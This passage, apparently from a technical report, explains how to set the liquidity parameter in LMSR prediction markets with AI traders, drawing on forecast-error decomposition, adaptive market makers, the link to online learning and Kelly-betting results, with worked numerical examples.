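A trader who buys only "yes" leaves q_no alone, and spending m dollars raises C by exactly m. The new price p′ therefore satisfies

1 − p′ = (1 − p) e^(−m/b).

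A model with 20 dollars to spend on "yes" can push the price from 0.5 to 0.59 if b = 100, and to 0.93 if b = 10. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) gives the cost of moving the price from p to p′ as b ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)). *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) gives the number of securities the model must buy as b times the change in the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

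| | b = 10 | b = 100 | b = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss, opening at 0.5 (dollars) | 6.9 | 69.3 | 693.1 |
| Highest price that 20 dollars can reach from 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Cost of moving the price from 0.5 to 0.8 (dollars) | 9.2 | 91.6 | 916.3 |
| Expected profit from that move if 0.8 is right (dollars) | 1.9 | 19.3 | 192.7 |

Traders' expected profit (bottom row) is proportional to b, so a thin market pays little for research. The database search described earlier is worth $8.20 to a trader at b = 100 but only 82 cents at b = 10. A sponsor who cuts b to save money may get forecasts from models that did no research.

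### Why traders stop short of their beliefs

A trader short of money stops before the price reaches its belief, as model C did earlier, so the price reflects a milder opinion than the trader holds.

With three outcomes, the price can hide which of two outcomes a trader thinks is likelier, as well as how strong the trader's opinion is. If an LMSR with b = 100 starts at one third each, a trader with 20 dollars can't lower any price below 0.273, because the trader would then lose more than 20 dollars if that outcome occurred. A trader with beliefs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 does best by moving the prices to 0.273, 0.273 and 0.454, and so does a trader with beliefs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, even though they disagree about which of the first two outcomes is likelier. Fortnow and Sami prove that under every market scoring rule meeting their smoothness conditions, traders with limited budgets and different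 beliefs can make identical trades, even if everyone knows everyone's budget.

In their remedy, the Scaled Scoring Mechanism, each trader submits a forecast r and a deposit D. Let B be the largest deposit that any trade could require, and let λ be the smaller of D/B and 1. The market moves its forecast a fraction λ of the way to r, and the trader's profit is λ times what it would be under the ordinary rule. A trader that trades once does best by reporting its true belief and depositing all it has, and the cap on the sponsor's loss doesn't rise.

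However, the price moves much less. If b = 100 and forecasts must stay between 0.01 and 0.99, B is 459.5 dollars. A model with 20 dollars and a belief of 0.8 then moves the price from 0.6 to 0.609. With the same money, it would move the price to 0.673 in an ordinary LMSR. The sponsor can still see the 0.8 in the model's report, so the mechanism suits a sponsor who wants each system's opinion as well as the pooled price.

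Risk aversion has a similar effect even on traders with plenty of money. A common model, which makes the algebra simple, values wealth W at −(1/a)e^(−aW). A larger a means more caution, and 1/a works like a budget, because at fixed prices the trader's spending is proportional to it. Let the trader believe x and buy r securities on "yes". If "yes" occurs it will be richer by r than if "no" occurs, so an extra dollar is then worth only e^(−ar) times as much to it. It stops buying at the price p′ where the gain and loss on one more security balance:

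x e^(−ar) (1 − p′) = (1 − x) p′.

Write ℓ(p) for the log-odds of p. Taking logarithms gives ℓ(p′) = ℓ(x) − ar, and since r = b[ℓ(p′) − ℓ(p)],

ℓ(p′) = [ℓ(x) + ab ℓ(p)] / (1 + ab).

The new log-odds are a weighted average of the log-odds of the trader's belief and the old price, and the old price gets more weight as b rises. A trader with 1/a = 100 dollars and a belief of 0.9 moves a price of 0.5 to 0.88 at b = 10, to 0.75 at b = 100 and to 0.55 at b = 1,000.

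Trading fees also keep the market price from fully reaching a buyer's belief. In the model of *Who Aggregates Information?*, a fee τ raises a buyer's price from p to p/(1 − τ), and buyers stop when that higher price equals their belief. With a 2 percent fee, a buyer who believes the probability is 0.8 stops when the market price reaches 0.784.

### Three sources of forecast error

If b is too high, traders can't move the price far enough. If it is too low, the price jumps about. Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, put the two problems into one equation. For a single security it reads

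true probability − current price = (true − clearing) + (clearing − settled) + (settled − current).

The clearing price is the price traders would reach by trading only with each other. The settled price is the price at which nobody wants to trade with the market maker any more. The three brackets are the sampling error, the market-maker bias and the convergence error.

Sampling error comes from noise in the traders' beliefs, so the sponsor can't reduce it by changing b. If the noise is independent across traders, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of traders N grows. Independence is doubtful for AI systems, since many of them learn from much the same text. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten models leaves 55 percent of a single model's error variance, and adding more models can't bring it below 50 percent. Dudík and colleagues don't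 analyze correlated beliefs.

The bias comes from the market maker. In a yes/no LMSR with the cautious traders described above, their equations reduce to

ℓ(settled price) = [Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(xᵢ) + b ℓ(opening price)] / (Σᵢ wᵢ + b),

where xᵢ is trader i's belief and wᵢ = 1/aᵢ is its effective budget. The market maker has the same effect as one more trader who brings b dollars and never stops believing the opening price. Suppose ten models with budgets of 100 dollars each would clear at 0.9 among themselves. If the market opens at 0.5, the price settles at 0.898 with b = 10, at 0.881 with b = 100 and at 0.75 with b = 1,000. For small b the bias is proportional to b, and Dudík and colleagues prove this for a wide class of cost functions. The bias stays the same if b grows in step with the traders' combined budgets.

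Reducing convergence error requires the opposite change in liquidity. For example, two models with budgets of 100 dollars and beliefs of 0.9 and 0.6, trading in turn from an opening price of 0.5, have a clearing price of 0.79.

| Price | b = 10 | b = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| After the 0.9 model trades | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| After the 0.6 model trades | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| After the 0.9 model trades again | 0.87 | 0.72 |
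| After the 0.6 model trades again | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Settled price | 0.78 | 0.70 |

At b = 10, the price would eventually settle almost exactly at the right value, but after four trades it still depends mostly on who traded last. At b = 100, the price has nearly settled after four trades, but at a value that is too low.

Dudík and colleagues prove that when b is small, prices converge at a speed proportional to b. In their simulation of ten traders on a question with five outcomes, a larger b gave more accurate prices when trading stopped early, and a smaller b did better when trading continued. Their formula for this simulation implies that if b is 1 percent of the traders' combined budgets, it takes about 115 trades to cut the remaining squared error to a tenth. A dozen AI systems that each trade two or three times would make at most 36 trades, so a sponsor with few trades should accept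 some bias and choose a larger b.

The same analysis also helps in deciding whether to give each outcome its own yes/no market. At equal bias, separate markets need between half and twice as many trades as a single LMSR to reach a given accuracy, so linking the prices saves at most half the trades. The separate markets always have a higher loss cap, though. For ten outcomes with b = 100 in the LMSR, the cap is $230.3 for the LMSR and at least $346.6 for the separate markets. The comparison assumes that each trader's beliefs are consistent. Dudík and colleagues cite experimental evidence that the LMSR may do better when traders' beliefs are inconsistent or when each trader knows about only some of the outcomes.

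The traders in this model never learn from the price, but real traders should, and one that recognizes another's caution could correct for it. The exact figures are therefore less reliable than the general lesson that b should be a modest fraction of the money that traders bring.

### Changing b while the market is open

The sponsor often doesn't know beforehand how much money will arrive. It can't simply change b later, because prices depend on q/b. If traders have moved the price to 0.7 in a market with b = 100 and the sponsor doubles b, the price drops to 0.60 without any trade.

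A safe way to add liquidity is to open a second LMSR at the current price alongside the first. If two LMSRs with parameters b₁ and b₂ always show the same price, the net number of shares they absorb is (b₁ + b₂) times the change in log-odds, the same as for a single LMSR with b = b₁ + b₂. Their loss caps also add, and adding liquidity late can be expensive. For example, adding 50 to b when the price is 0.9 raises the maximum loss by up to 50 ln 10 = 115.1 dollars.

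It would be more convenient if the market deepened by itself as people traded, but an LMSR can't do this. Suppose traders buy a thousand securities on "yes" and a thousand on "no". Adding the same number to every quantity adds that number to C without changing its slope or curvature, so the next trade moves the price as far as it would in an empty market. *Automated Market Makers for Decentralized Finance (DeFi)* (2020) reports a general result by Abraham Othman and his co-authors that no market maker can combine three properties: a cost that doesn't depend on how a trader splits up a purchase, prices that always add up to 1, and liquidity that grows with activity.

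Othman, Sandholm and colleagues (2010) gave up the prices that add up to 1. Their market maker uses the LMSR formula but lets b grow with the number of securities sold:

b(q) = α Σⱼ qⱼ,  C(q) = b(q) ln Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b(q)).

A purchase now does two things. It shifts the odds, as in any LMSR, and it raises b by α for every security bought. The price charges for both:

pᵢ = πᵢ + αH, where H = −Σⱼ πⱼ ln πⱼ

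and πᵢ is the ordinary LMSR price at the current b. H is positive unless the outcome is certain, so the N prices add up to 1 + αNH. On a yes/no question with α = 0.05 and even odds, each security costs 0.535 and the pair costs 1.07. The market maker has to stop traders from selling pairs they don't own, since each sale would be a sure profit of 7 cents. A trader who thinks "yes" is overpriced buys "no" instead.

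In return, the sponsor gets a deep market for a small subsidy. If the program's count starts at 100 securities of each kind, which nobody holds, then b is 10 and the sponsor can lose at most 6.9 dollars. Once traders have bought 900 of each, b has risen to 100. The sponsor has then collected 962.4 dollars and owes 900 whatever the answer, a profit of 62.4 dollars. If traders instead hold 1,000 on "yes" and 800 on "no", which corresponds to a probability of 88 percent, the sponsor still makes 5.8 dollars when the answer is "yes".

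Traders pay for this through a surcharge that doesn't shrink however busy the market gets. With α = 0.05 and even odds, a model that puts the probability between 0.465 and 0.535 has no reason to trade. The sponsor should read πᵢ as the forecast, but πᵢ will miss small corrections. That seems acceptable for a popular question on which systems disagree strongly. It is less attractive if the sponsor opens the market at a good public price and hopes for refinements of two or three percentage points.

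Other designs let b depend on the total volume of trade. In 2014 Abernethy, Frongillo and colleagues, in *A General Volume-Parameterized Market Making Framework*, listed five properties that a sponsor might want:

- The worst-case loss is finite.
- No sequence of trades guarantees a profit.
- Buying a bundle never makes the next identical bundle cheaper.
- Liquidity increases with volume.
- The gap between buying and selling prices shrinks towards zero as volume grows.

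A proof shows that no market with two or more securities can have all five properties if its prices depend only on past trades, except in the trivial case where payoffs are the same in every outcome. An ordinary LMSR lacks growing liquidity, and an earlier design that accepts only purchases has a widening gap. The "perspective market" proposed with this proof lacks the third property, so a trader who buys "yes" can sometimes leave "yes" cheaper for the next buyer. This is a problem for a sponsor because it weakens the link between traders' beliefs and price movements.

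Volume is also a poor measure of information when the traders are programs. Ten copies of one model can trade with each other and deepen the market without adding any information to the forecast. The impossibility proof doesn't cover rules that use outside facts such as the date. A sponsor can therefore announce in advance that it will add a second LMSR on a given day, for instance just before a company publishes its accounts.

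### Letting an algorithm choose

Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning*, let liquidity go down as well as up. Their market maker starts with M candidate cost functions C₁, …, C_M, such as LMSRs with different values of b, and gives them weights w₁, …, w_M that add up to 1. It combines them into

C_mix(q; w) = (1/β) ln Σₖ wₖ exp(β Cₖ(q)).

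The resulting prices are a weighted average of the candidates' prices. After every trade a learning algorithm changes the weights from w to w′. Such a change can lower C_mix at the current quantities, and a trader could then collect money for buying nothing. To prevent this, a trader who moves the quantities from q to q′ pays

C_mix(q′; w′) − C_mix(q; w) + fee,

where the fee is the largest amount by which the new weights lower C_mix at any quantities at all, or zero if they lower it nowhere. With this fee no sequence of trades guarantees a profit.

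The sponsor's loss also stays capped. If every candidate has Cₖ(0) = 0 and the market opens at q = 0, the cap is the largest of the candidates' caps plus (1/β) ln M. For two yes/no LMSRs with b = 1 and b = 12, and β = 1, the cap is 12 ln 2 + ln 2 = 9.0 dollars, compared with 8.3 for the deeper market alone. A larger β reduces the extra term but adds curvature when the candidates' prices differ, so trades move the price further.

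The algorithm scores each candidate on the slippage the trade would have caused under it, relative to the average, and on the most the sponsor would lose under it if trading stopped now. It shifts weight towards candidates with low scores, but keeps a little on all of them so that any can recover later.

Its guarantee concerns regret, the total score minus that of the best choice in hindsight, where the best choice may switch between candidates up to J times. If no single score exceeds S in size, the regret over T trades is at most

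2S √(2T [(J + 1) ln M + J ln(e(T − 1)/J)]).

The average per trade tends slowly to zero. With two candidates and three switches, the bound is 0.43S per trade after 1,000 trades and 0.054S after 100,000. This bound applies to the weighted average of the candidates' scores. For the market that traders face, Nueve and colleagues need further assumptions, including that the fees stay small and that the right candidate soon dominates after each switch.

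All the evidence comes from simulation, with a scripted flow of orders and two candidates, b = 1 and b = 12. When the orders were repeated purchases in one direction, the market became thinner to limit the sponsor's exposure. When small purchases and sales alternated, it became deeper. Neither the score nor the simulation measures forecast accuracy, and Nueve and colleagues leave the connection with information aggregation for future work.

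The gap matters because several informed systems that agree the price is wrong will also buy steadily in one direction. The algorithm then cuts the reward for their information just as they supply it. The one-trade proof of honesty no longer applies, since a trade now affects the weights at which the trader pays. The paper proves only that some range of trade sizes stays profitable if the updates are small enough. For now, a sponsor who pays for forecasts has little reason to prefer this mechanism to a fixed b.

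### A simulation that set liquidity alongside everything else

The more a sponsor spends on liquidity, the less it has left for finding information and checking outcomes. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) simulates this tradeoff, with hypotheses written down beforehand. In each simulated world, a sponsor has a budget of 400 for up to 60 yes/no questions about whether a dataset will come out within 12 days. Each question it lists costs b ln 2 for an LMSR, plus the costs of monitoring the news and reviewing the settlement. If the sponsor listed all 60 and spent nothing on monitoring or review, it could afford b = 9.6.

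Of the thirty participants who trade, ten have strong agents, which recognise when a news item repeats an old one, and ten have weak agents, which count repeats as fresh evidence. The other ten are slow traders with only private information. The market's score is the total reduction in squared error from the opening forecast to the final price across the questions, minus 0.5 for each question settled wrongly. Chen and colleagues tuned the designs on ten worlds and reported results on forty others.

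In one experiment, researchers started from a hand-set design and replaced one function at a time with an ideal version. Ideal liquidity added 0.37 to the score when it was introduced first, but made almost no difference (−0.03) when it was introduced last. Better information added 0.09 when it came first and 0.33 when it came last. This is probably because evidence is of little use in a market too thin for anyone to profit from it, while extra depth doesn't help once other limits have been removed. A sponsor who tests values of the liquidity parameter b with everything else fixed can therefore badly misjudge how much changing b can improve the score.

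Tuning all the functions together raised the score from 2.62 to 4.69, and did better than tuning them separately in 37 of 40 worlds. In the separate version, the market maker minimised its own loss and so chose the smallest b available. Most of the gain, however, came from switching the trading rule to batch clearing, which collects the orders in each period and fills them all at one price. That change alone raised the score from 2.53 to 4.69, but it helped only when slow traders were present. Paying for news per report encouraged repeats and raised wrong settlements from 0.80 to 2.22 per world.

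In six further worlds, the language models Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 read generated news on 180 questions and gave a probability for each day. The program then replayed those probabilities through every market design, so the models never saw a price or chose a trade. Batch clearing improved the score in all six worlds when the sponsor paid only for new evidence, but it no longer protected the slow traders. Repeated news hardly affected either model, although the simulation had assumed it would affect weak agents.

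The liquidity figures of 0.37 and −0.03 come only from the forty worlds with simple programmed traders. Chen and colleagues set every parameter themselves and describe the six Claude worlds as a pilot. The result is good evidence that the value of liquidity depends on the rest of the design, but it doesn't show which b is right for a real market.

### Picking b

According to Dudík and colleagues, people who run these markets usually choose b by simulation. A sponsor can first narrow the range with a few calculations. Suppose it can afford to lose 100 dollars on a yes/no question that opens at 0.5, and expects ten AI systems to risk about 100 dollars each.

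1. Find the largest b that the budget allows. This is the budget divided by ln(1/p), where p is the opening price of the least likely outcome. Here it is 100/0.693 = 144.
2. Add up what the traders will risk and take about a tenth of it. The total is 1,000 dollars, so b = 100. If the traders behave like the cautious ones described above, the settled price is then at most about 2 percentage points from their clearing price.
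3. Check that research pays. The database search earns a system an average of 0.082b. If the search costs 3 dollars, b must be at least 36.5.
4. Check how far one system can push the price. At b = 100, a trader with 100 dollars can move it from 0.5 to 0.82. If that is too much, the sponsor can limit deposits. With 50 dollars the trader reaches 0.70.
5. Adjust for the number of trades. If each system will trade only once or twice, b should be nearer to 144. If they will trade hundreds of times, it can be well below 100.

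The one-tenth ratio in step 2 is a rule of thumb, and it relies on an estimate of the traders' money that may be several times too high or too low. If the sponsor funds the accounts itself, it knows the total and can set the ratio exactly. If it has no idea how much money the traders have, it can open with a small b and add a second LMSR when more money arrives.

Sometimes the limits conflict, usually because the sponsor has spread its budget over too many questions. With 1,000 dollars for 100 questions, each market gets 10 dollars and b can't exceed 14.4. The 3-dollar search then earns only 1.19 dollars on average, so no sensible operator will pay for it. With 25 questions, b can be 57.7 and the same search earns an average of 4.75 dollars. Asking fewer questions is probably a better use of the money, unless the systems already have the information they need.

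Before opening the market, the sponsor can test several values of b with the replay method of Chen and colleagues. The sponsor asks the systems once for forecasts on questions whose answers it knows and they don't, runs the same forecasts through markets with different values of b, and compares the errors of the final prices. A replay can't show how the systems would react to each other's trades, so the sponsor should still watch the first live markets for prices that swing with every trade or barely move.

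## Reading the market as a learning algorithm

A market maker changes its prices after every trade, much as a learning algorithm changes its estimates after every observation. Chen and Vaughan proved that any cost-function market with a capped loss and smoothly moving prices is also an algorithm for a standard learning problem, and that the cap on the sponsor's loss becomes a limit on the algorithm's mistakes. They suggest that this helps explain why market prices are often accurate. But showing that the price will be nearly as good as the best AI system in the market requires a different theorem, which applies to a different kind of market.

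### Learning from expert advice

The learning problem has N experts and T rounds. Before round t, the algorithm assigns the experts nonnegative weights wᵢ(t) that sum to 1. It then receives a loss ℓᵢ(t) between 0 and 1 for each expert, and its own loss is the weighted average Σᵢ wᵢ(t)ℓᵢ(t). (In this section ℓ is a loss, not the log-odds.) Let Lᵢ be the total loss of expert i. The algorithm's regret is its own total loss minus the smallest Lᵢ, and it has "no regret" if the regret per round tends to zero as T grows. This must hold for every sequence of losses, even if an opponent who knows the algorithm chooses them.

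An obvious method, Follow the Leader, puts all the weight on whichever expert has the lowest total loss so far. It can lose much more than the best expert. Suppose two experts lose 0.5 and 0 in the first round, and after that their losses alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0). The leader is then always the expert about to lose 1. Over 1,001 rounds, Follow the Leader loses about 1,000, while each expert loses about 500.

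Weighted Majority moves its weights gradually instead:

wᵢ(t) = exp(−ηLᵢ(t − 1)) / Σⱼ exp(−ηLⱼ(t − 1)).

Here Lᵢ(t − 1) is the expert's total loss before round t, and the learning rate η sets how strongly the algorithm reacts to past losses. On the same 1,001 rounds with η = 0.026, the weights stay within half a percentage point of 50 percent. The algorithm loses about 503.5, only 3.5 more than the better expert.

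Follow the Regularized Leader is the general recipe. It chooses the weights that minimise

Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ(t − 1) + (1/η)R(w),

where the regulariser R is a convex function that penalises lopsided weights. Dropping R gives Follow the Leader. Setting R(w) = Σᵢ wᵢ ln wᵢ gives Weighted Majority: at the minimum, Lᵢ + (1/η)(ln wᵢ + 1) must be the same for every expert, so wᵢ is proportional to exp(−ηLᵢ).

### From trades to losses

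The Weighted Majority formula is the LMSR price formula with −ηLᵢ in place of qᵢ/b. Chen and Vaughan extend this correspondence to other cost functions.

| Learning algorithm | Market maker |
|---|---|
| Expert i | Security on outcome i |
| Weight wᵢ | Price pᵢ |
| Losses ℓ(t) in round t | A trade in which traders sell εℓᵢ(t) of each security i |
| Total losses L | Quantities q = −εL |
| Regulariser | Dual function R |
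| Learning rate η | ε/b in the LMSR |

The weights are w(t) = p(−εL(t − 1)), where ε is the number of securities sold per unit of loss. Selling a security lowers its price, just as a loss lowers an expert's weight, and a purchase counts as a negative loss. If two experts have lost 30 and 50, the matching LMSR with ε = 1 and b = 100 has q = (−30, −50), and the first security's price is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)) = 0.55. Weighted Majority with η = 0.01 gives the first expert the same weight.

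### Why a capped loss means low regret

In the proof, the learner simulates a market, enters the experts' losses as trades and uses the resulting prices as its weights. The market must have a worst-case loss of at most B, and its prices must not move too fast. Chen and Vaughan call prices φ-stable if, at every q,

Σᵢ Σⱼ |∂pᵢ/∂qⱼ| ≤ φ.

The first step compares the cost of a small trade with what it would cost at the opening prices. Let the trade r include at most ε of each security. Once a fraction s of the trade has gone through, the absolute price changes add up to at most sεφ. At that point the rate at which the trader pays differs from the opening rate by at most ε × sεφ. Integrating over s from 0 to 1 gives

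|C(q + r) − C(q) − Σᵢ pᵢ(q)rᵢ| ≤ ε²φ/2.

Now enter the losses as trades, r(t) = −εℓ(t). The weights are the opening prices, so in round t the market maker collects at most −ε Σᵢ wᵢ(t)ℓᵢ(t) + ε²φ/2. Over T rounds it collects at most −εL_alg + Tε²φ/2, where L_alg is the learner's total loss. If outcome i occurred, the market maker would pay out qᵢ = −εLᵢ. Its payout minus its takings cannot exceed B, so

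−εLᵢ + εL_alg − Tε²φ/2 ≤ B.

Dividing by ε and rearranging gives

L_alg − Lᵢ ≤ B/ε + εφT/2.

This holds for every expert, including the best one. The first term is large if ε is small and the learner reacts too slowly, and the second is large if the learner overreacts. At ε = √(2B/(φT)) the two are equal, and

regret ≤ √(2BφT).

A learner that doesn't know T in advance can restart in periods of increasing length and keep a similar bound.

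For the LMSR, B is b ln N. Buying security i raises its price at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/b and lowers each other price at the rate pᵢpⱼ/b. Adding up the absolute values for all the securities gives (2/b)(1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²), which is less than 2/b. With φ = 2/b, the bound becomes

regret ≤ √(2 × b ln N × (2/b) × T) = 2√(T ln N).

With two experts and 10,000 rounds this is about 167 in total, or 0.017 per round. With 100 rounds it is 17, or 0.17 per round. (For two experts φ is really only 1/b, which lowers the first figure to 118.)

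The liquidity parameter b cancels because doubling it doubles the loss cap and halves how far a given trade moves prices, and the learner offsets both effects by doubling ε. The learner's best choice is ε = b√(ln N/T), so the learning rate ε/b is √(ln N/T) for any b. The sponsor of a real market can't make this adjustment because traders choose the size of their trades, so b still matters a lot in practice.

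### Liquidity as a learning rate

The dual form of the cost function shows which learning algorithm a market matches. Market prices maximise p · q − R(p). Substituting q = −εL, the weights maximise −ε Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ − R(w), or equivalently minimise

Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ + (1/ε)R(w).

This pricing rule is Follow the Regularized Leader with the dual function R as its regulariser, so a sponsor who chooses a convex cost function also chooses a regulariser. In the LMSR, R(p) is b Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ. If one security counts as one unit of loss, the learning rate is 1/b. The same purchase therefore moves prices much more when b = 10 than when b = 1,000.

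The quadratic market corresponds to online gradient descent, which moves the weights by an amount proportional to the latest losses. Chen and Vaughan bound its regret by N√T. With a thousand outcomes and 10,000 rounds, that bound is 100,000, which is useless because no algorithm can lose more than 10,000. Adding up the price changes more tightly gives φ = (N − 1)/b and lowers the bound to about 4,470, but the LMSR's bound is 526. These worst-case bounds don't measure forecast accuracy, but they fit the earlier finding that the quadratic rule performs badly with many outcomes.

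*Learning in Random Utility Models via Online Decision Problems* (Melo, 2022) reaches the same family of algorithms from the economics of choice. If someone adds random noise to each qᵢ and picks the largest total, then for one standard kind of noise, the chance of picking outcome i is exactly the LMSR price. Melo proves that a large class of such models has no regret and connects them with prediction markets. Some of these models group similar options, which gives a designer another way to build a cost function. In an election market, for instance, buying "A wins narrowly" could lower the price of "A wins easily" more than the price of "B wins".

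The match also covers markets for linked securities. Abernethy et al. (2013) replace expert advice with online linear optimisation, where the algorithm chooses a point from any bounded convex set and its loss is a weighted sum of the point's coordinates. In the earlier example of three suppliers, the set would be the consistent prices for the pairwise bets. If R varies by at most K over the set, and each update moves the point by at most Mη² (using a distance derived from R), the regret over T rounds is at most K/η + ηMT. Choosing η to minimise this bound gives 2√(KMT), so regret still grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

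Regret and the sponsor's loss differ only in whether the price moves during a trade. A learner's losses are calculated using the weights it held before the round, as if a trader could fill a whole order at the posted price. A cost function raises the price during the purchase, so the trader pays the slippage. Summed over many trades, slippage explains why regret can grow with T while the sponsor's loss stays capped.

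Suppose a programmer writes an LMSR with b = 100 that fills whole orders at the posted price. A trader could buy ten securities at 0.50, which moves the price to 0.525, and then sell them all at 0.525 for a riskless profit of 25 cents. The sale returns the price to 0.50, so an AI system could repeat the trade thousands of times an hour, and the sponsor's loss would have no limit.

### The experts are outcomes

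Abernethy and colleagues explicitly state that each expert in Chen and Vaughan's theorem is a possible outcome, not a forecaster, and that the trades determine its losses. If traders on a yes/no question have bought 300 securities on yes and 100 on no, the best expert in hindsight is "yes" because traders bought more of it, and the regret bound does not depend on which answer is true.

So the theorem doesn't imply that the price will be nearly as good as the best AI trader's forecast. Suppose ten models rely on the same false news report and push the price of yes to 0.95. An eleventh model detects that the report is false but can only afford to bring the price down to 0.90, which is still badly wrong even though the regret bound holds.

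The incentive for honesty comes from the scoring rule, under the conditions of the one-trade proof. The theorem provides no such incentive, because it covers every sequence of trades, including random ones and ones meant to mislead. *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning* (2014) makes the related point that Chen and Vaughan study the market maker and do not model the traders directly.

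Chen and Vaughan suggest that markets learn probabilities by treating trades as training data. This seems to explain well why prices respond steadily to trades. However, a stable algorithm trained on bad data gives bad answers, so the accuracy has to come from the traders. A more certain benefit of the comparison with learning is that it provides methods for computing prices. LMSR prices on rankings are too hard to compute exactly, so researchers have approximated them with a version of Weighted Majority for learning rankings.

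### When the experts are the traders

A market can be guaranteed to forecast nearly as well as its best trader only if it weights traders by their records. Wealth can provide these weights, because traders who forecast well grow richer and can move later prices further. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyses this process for traders who follow the Kelly rule, betting to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth.

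Take a yes/no question with price p. Let trader i have belief xᵢ and a share wᵢ of all the traders' money. Under the Kelly rule it buys

wᵢ(xᵢ − p) / (p(1 − p))

securities on yes, where a negative number means a sale. A trader with 100 dollars and a belief of 0.8 who finds a price of 0.6 spends 50 dollars on 83.3 securities. It ends with 133.3 dollars if the answer is yes and 50 if it is no. In each case, its wealth has changed by the factor

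(probability it gave to the actual outcome) / (price of that outcome).

The market clears when purchases equal sales, so Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − p) = 0. Since the shares add up to 1,

p = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ.

The clearing price is thus the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose three models start with equal money and put the chance of yes at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, respectively, on each of three questions, and the answer is yes every time.

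| | Share of the 0.9 model | Share of the 0.6 model | Share of the 0.3 model | Price of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Question 2 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.700 |
| Question 3 | 0.643 | 0.286 | 0.071 | 0.771 |
| After question 3 | 0.750 | 0.222 | 0.028 | |

The price has risen because money has moved to the model with the best record, even though no model has changed its forecast. The models' shares of the money follow Bayes' law, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, as if each starting share were the prior probability that the model is the right one to believe.

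To measure accuracy over many questions, Beygelzimer and colleagues use log loss, which is −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome. Let L be the market's total log loss and Lᵢ the total for trader i. Multiplying the wealth factors from all the questions gives trader i a final share of

wᵢ exp(L − Lᵢ).

No share can exceed 1, because the traders only pass money among themselves. Taking logarithms gives

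L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

This holds for every trader, every set of forecasts and every sequence of outcomes. For three models with equal starting money, the market's total log loss exceeds the best model's by at most ln 3, about 1.1. In the table, the market's loss is 1.13 and the best model's is 0.32, a gap of 0.81.

The limit of 1.1 applies to the whole series, however many questions it contains, so over 1,000 questions it averages 0.0011 each. On a single question, it guarantees only that the price of the true outcome is at least a third of the probability that the best model gave it. To get the lower average, a sponsor has to keep the accounts open from one question to the next.

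The traders' wealth shares are the weights that Weighted Majority would give them as experts, using log loss and a learning rate of 1. The method also works with many weak entrants. If all 274 bots in the Metaculus contest started with equal money and bet by the Kelly rule, the market's total log loss could exceed the best bot's by at most ln 274, or about 5.6, which is 0.056 per question over 100 questions.

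### Why an LMSR doesn't inherit the guarantee

The result requires a market-clearing price. Beygelzimer and colleagues assume that an auctioneer matches buyers with sellers without ever making or losing money, and that traders ignore their own effect on the price. In an LMSR, by contrast, the sponsor's subsidy adds money, and the price depends on who traded last.

Suppose the best model correctly puts the chance of yes at 0.9 on each of 100 questions, but another model always trades last and moves the price to 0.5, whatever it was before. The LMSR's final price then has an expected log loss 0.37 higher than the best model's on every question, or 37 higher in total. At b = 100, the last model loses an average of $36.80 per question, so it will eventually run out of money. But a larger budget would let it continue for longer, and a rich operator could spoil many forecasts.

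The theorem also requires traders to bet by the Kelly rule, which doesn't maximise expected profit. At a price of 0.6, the trader with 100 dollars and a belief of 0.8 ends with an average of 116.7 dollars under the Kelly rule and 133.3 if it stakes everything on yes. But a system that always stakes everything has only a one in three chance of surviving five such questions, even if its beliefs are correct. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that a Kelly bettor with a worse forecasting record can then collect the money and make the market less accurate. They suggest offering Kelly betting as an explicit option.

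A sponsor could have its software place a Kelly bet for each system, based on the probability the system reports. But a system trained to maximise average profit would do best by reporting 1 instead of 0.8, as long as its bet had little effect on the price. A sponsor can't count on both the one-trade proof of honesty and the Kelly theorem for the same trader, because the first assumes the trader cares only about average profit and the second assumes it values money logarithmically.

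Many real bettors stake only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as full Kelly betting with the belief

λx + (1 − λ)p,

so a trader can use λ to express how much it trusts itself over the market. Giving the market some weight is often wise. In an online contest called ProbabilitySports, a plain average of the forecasts outperformed 99.7 percent of the participants. With fractional bettors, the clearing price weights each belief by λ times wealth.

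Caution also changes how the market learns. In a simulation of 100 full Kelly bettors with fixed random beliefs, the price closely tracked how often the event had occurred over 150 rounds. When the bettors staked only a fifth of the full Kelly amount (λ = 0.2), the price was more volatile and behaved as if each result lost 4 percent of its weight each round, so that a result from 17 rounds earlier counted half as much as the latest one. Discounting older results might suit a sponsor whose models change often, but it makes the forecast noisier if they don't.

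### Markets of programmed traders

Machine-learning researchers have built markets in which every trader is a trained model and the clearing price is the combined prediction. *Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, 2011) shows that the traders' attitude to risk determines how the market combines their beliefs. Suppose three equally rich traders put the chance of yes at 0.95, 0.6 and 0.5. If they have logarithmic utility, the price is the average, 0.68. If they have the exponential utility used in the previous section and are equally risk-averse, the price is the normalised geometric mean, 0.75. If they care only about average profit and can't go into debt, Storkey gives the median, 0.60.

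The median rule is exact only near even odds, because securities on the two sides cost different amounts. Such traders stake all their money, so the market clears when the share of money on yes equals the price of yes. If three traders have beliefs of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the market clears at 0.85, below the median of 0.90. The clearing price therefore depends on the traders' attitude to risk as well as their beliefs, even when they are all honest and well funded.

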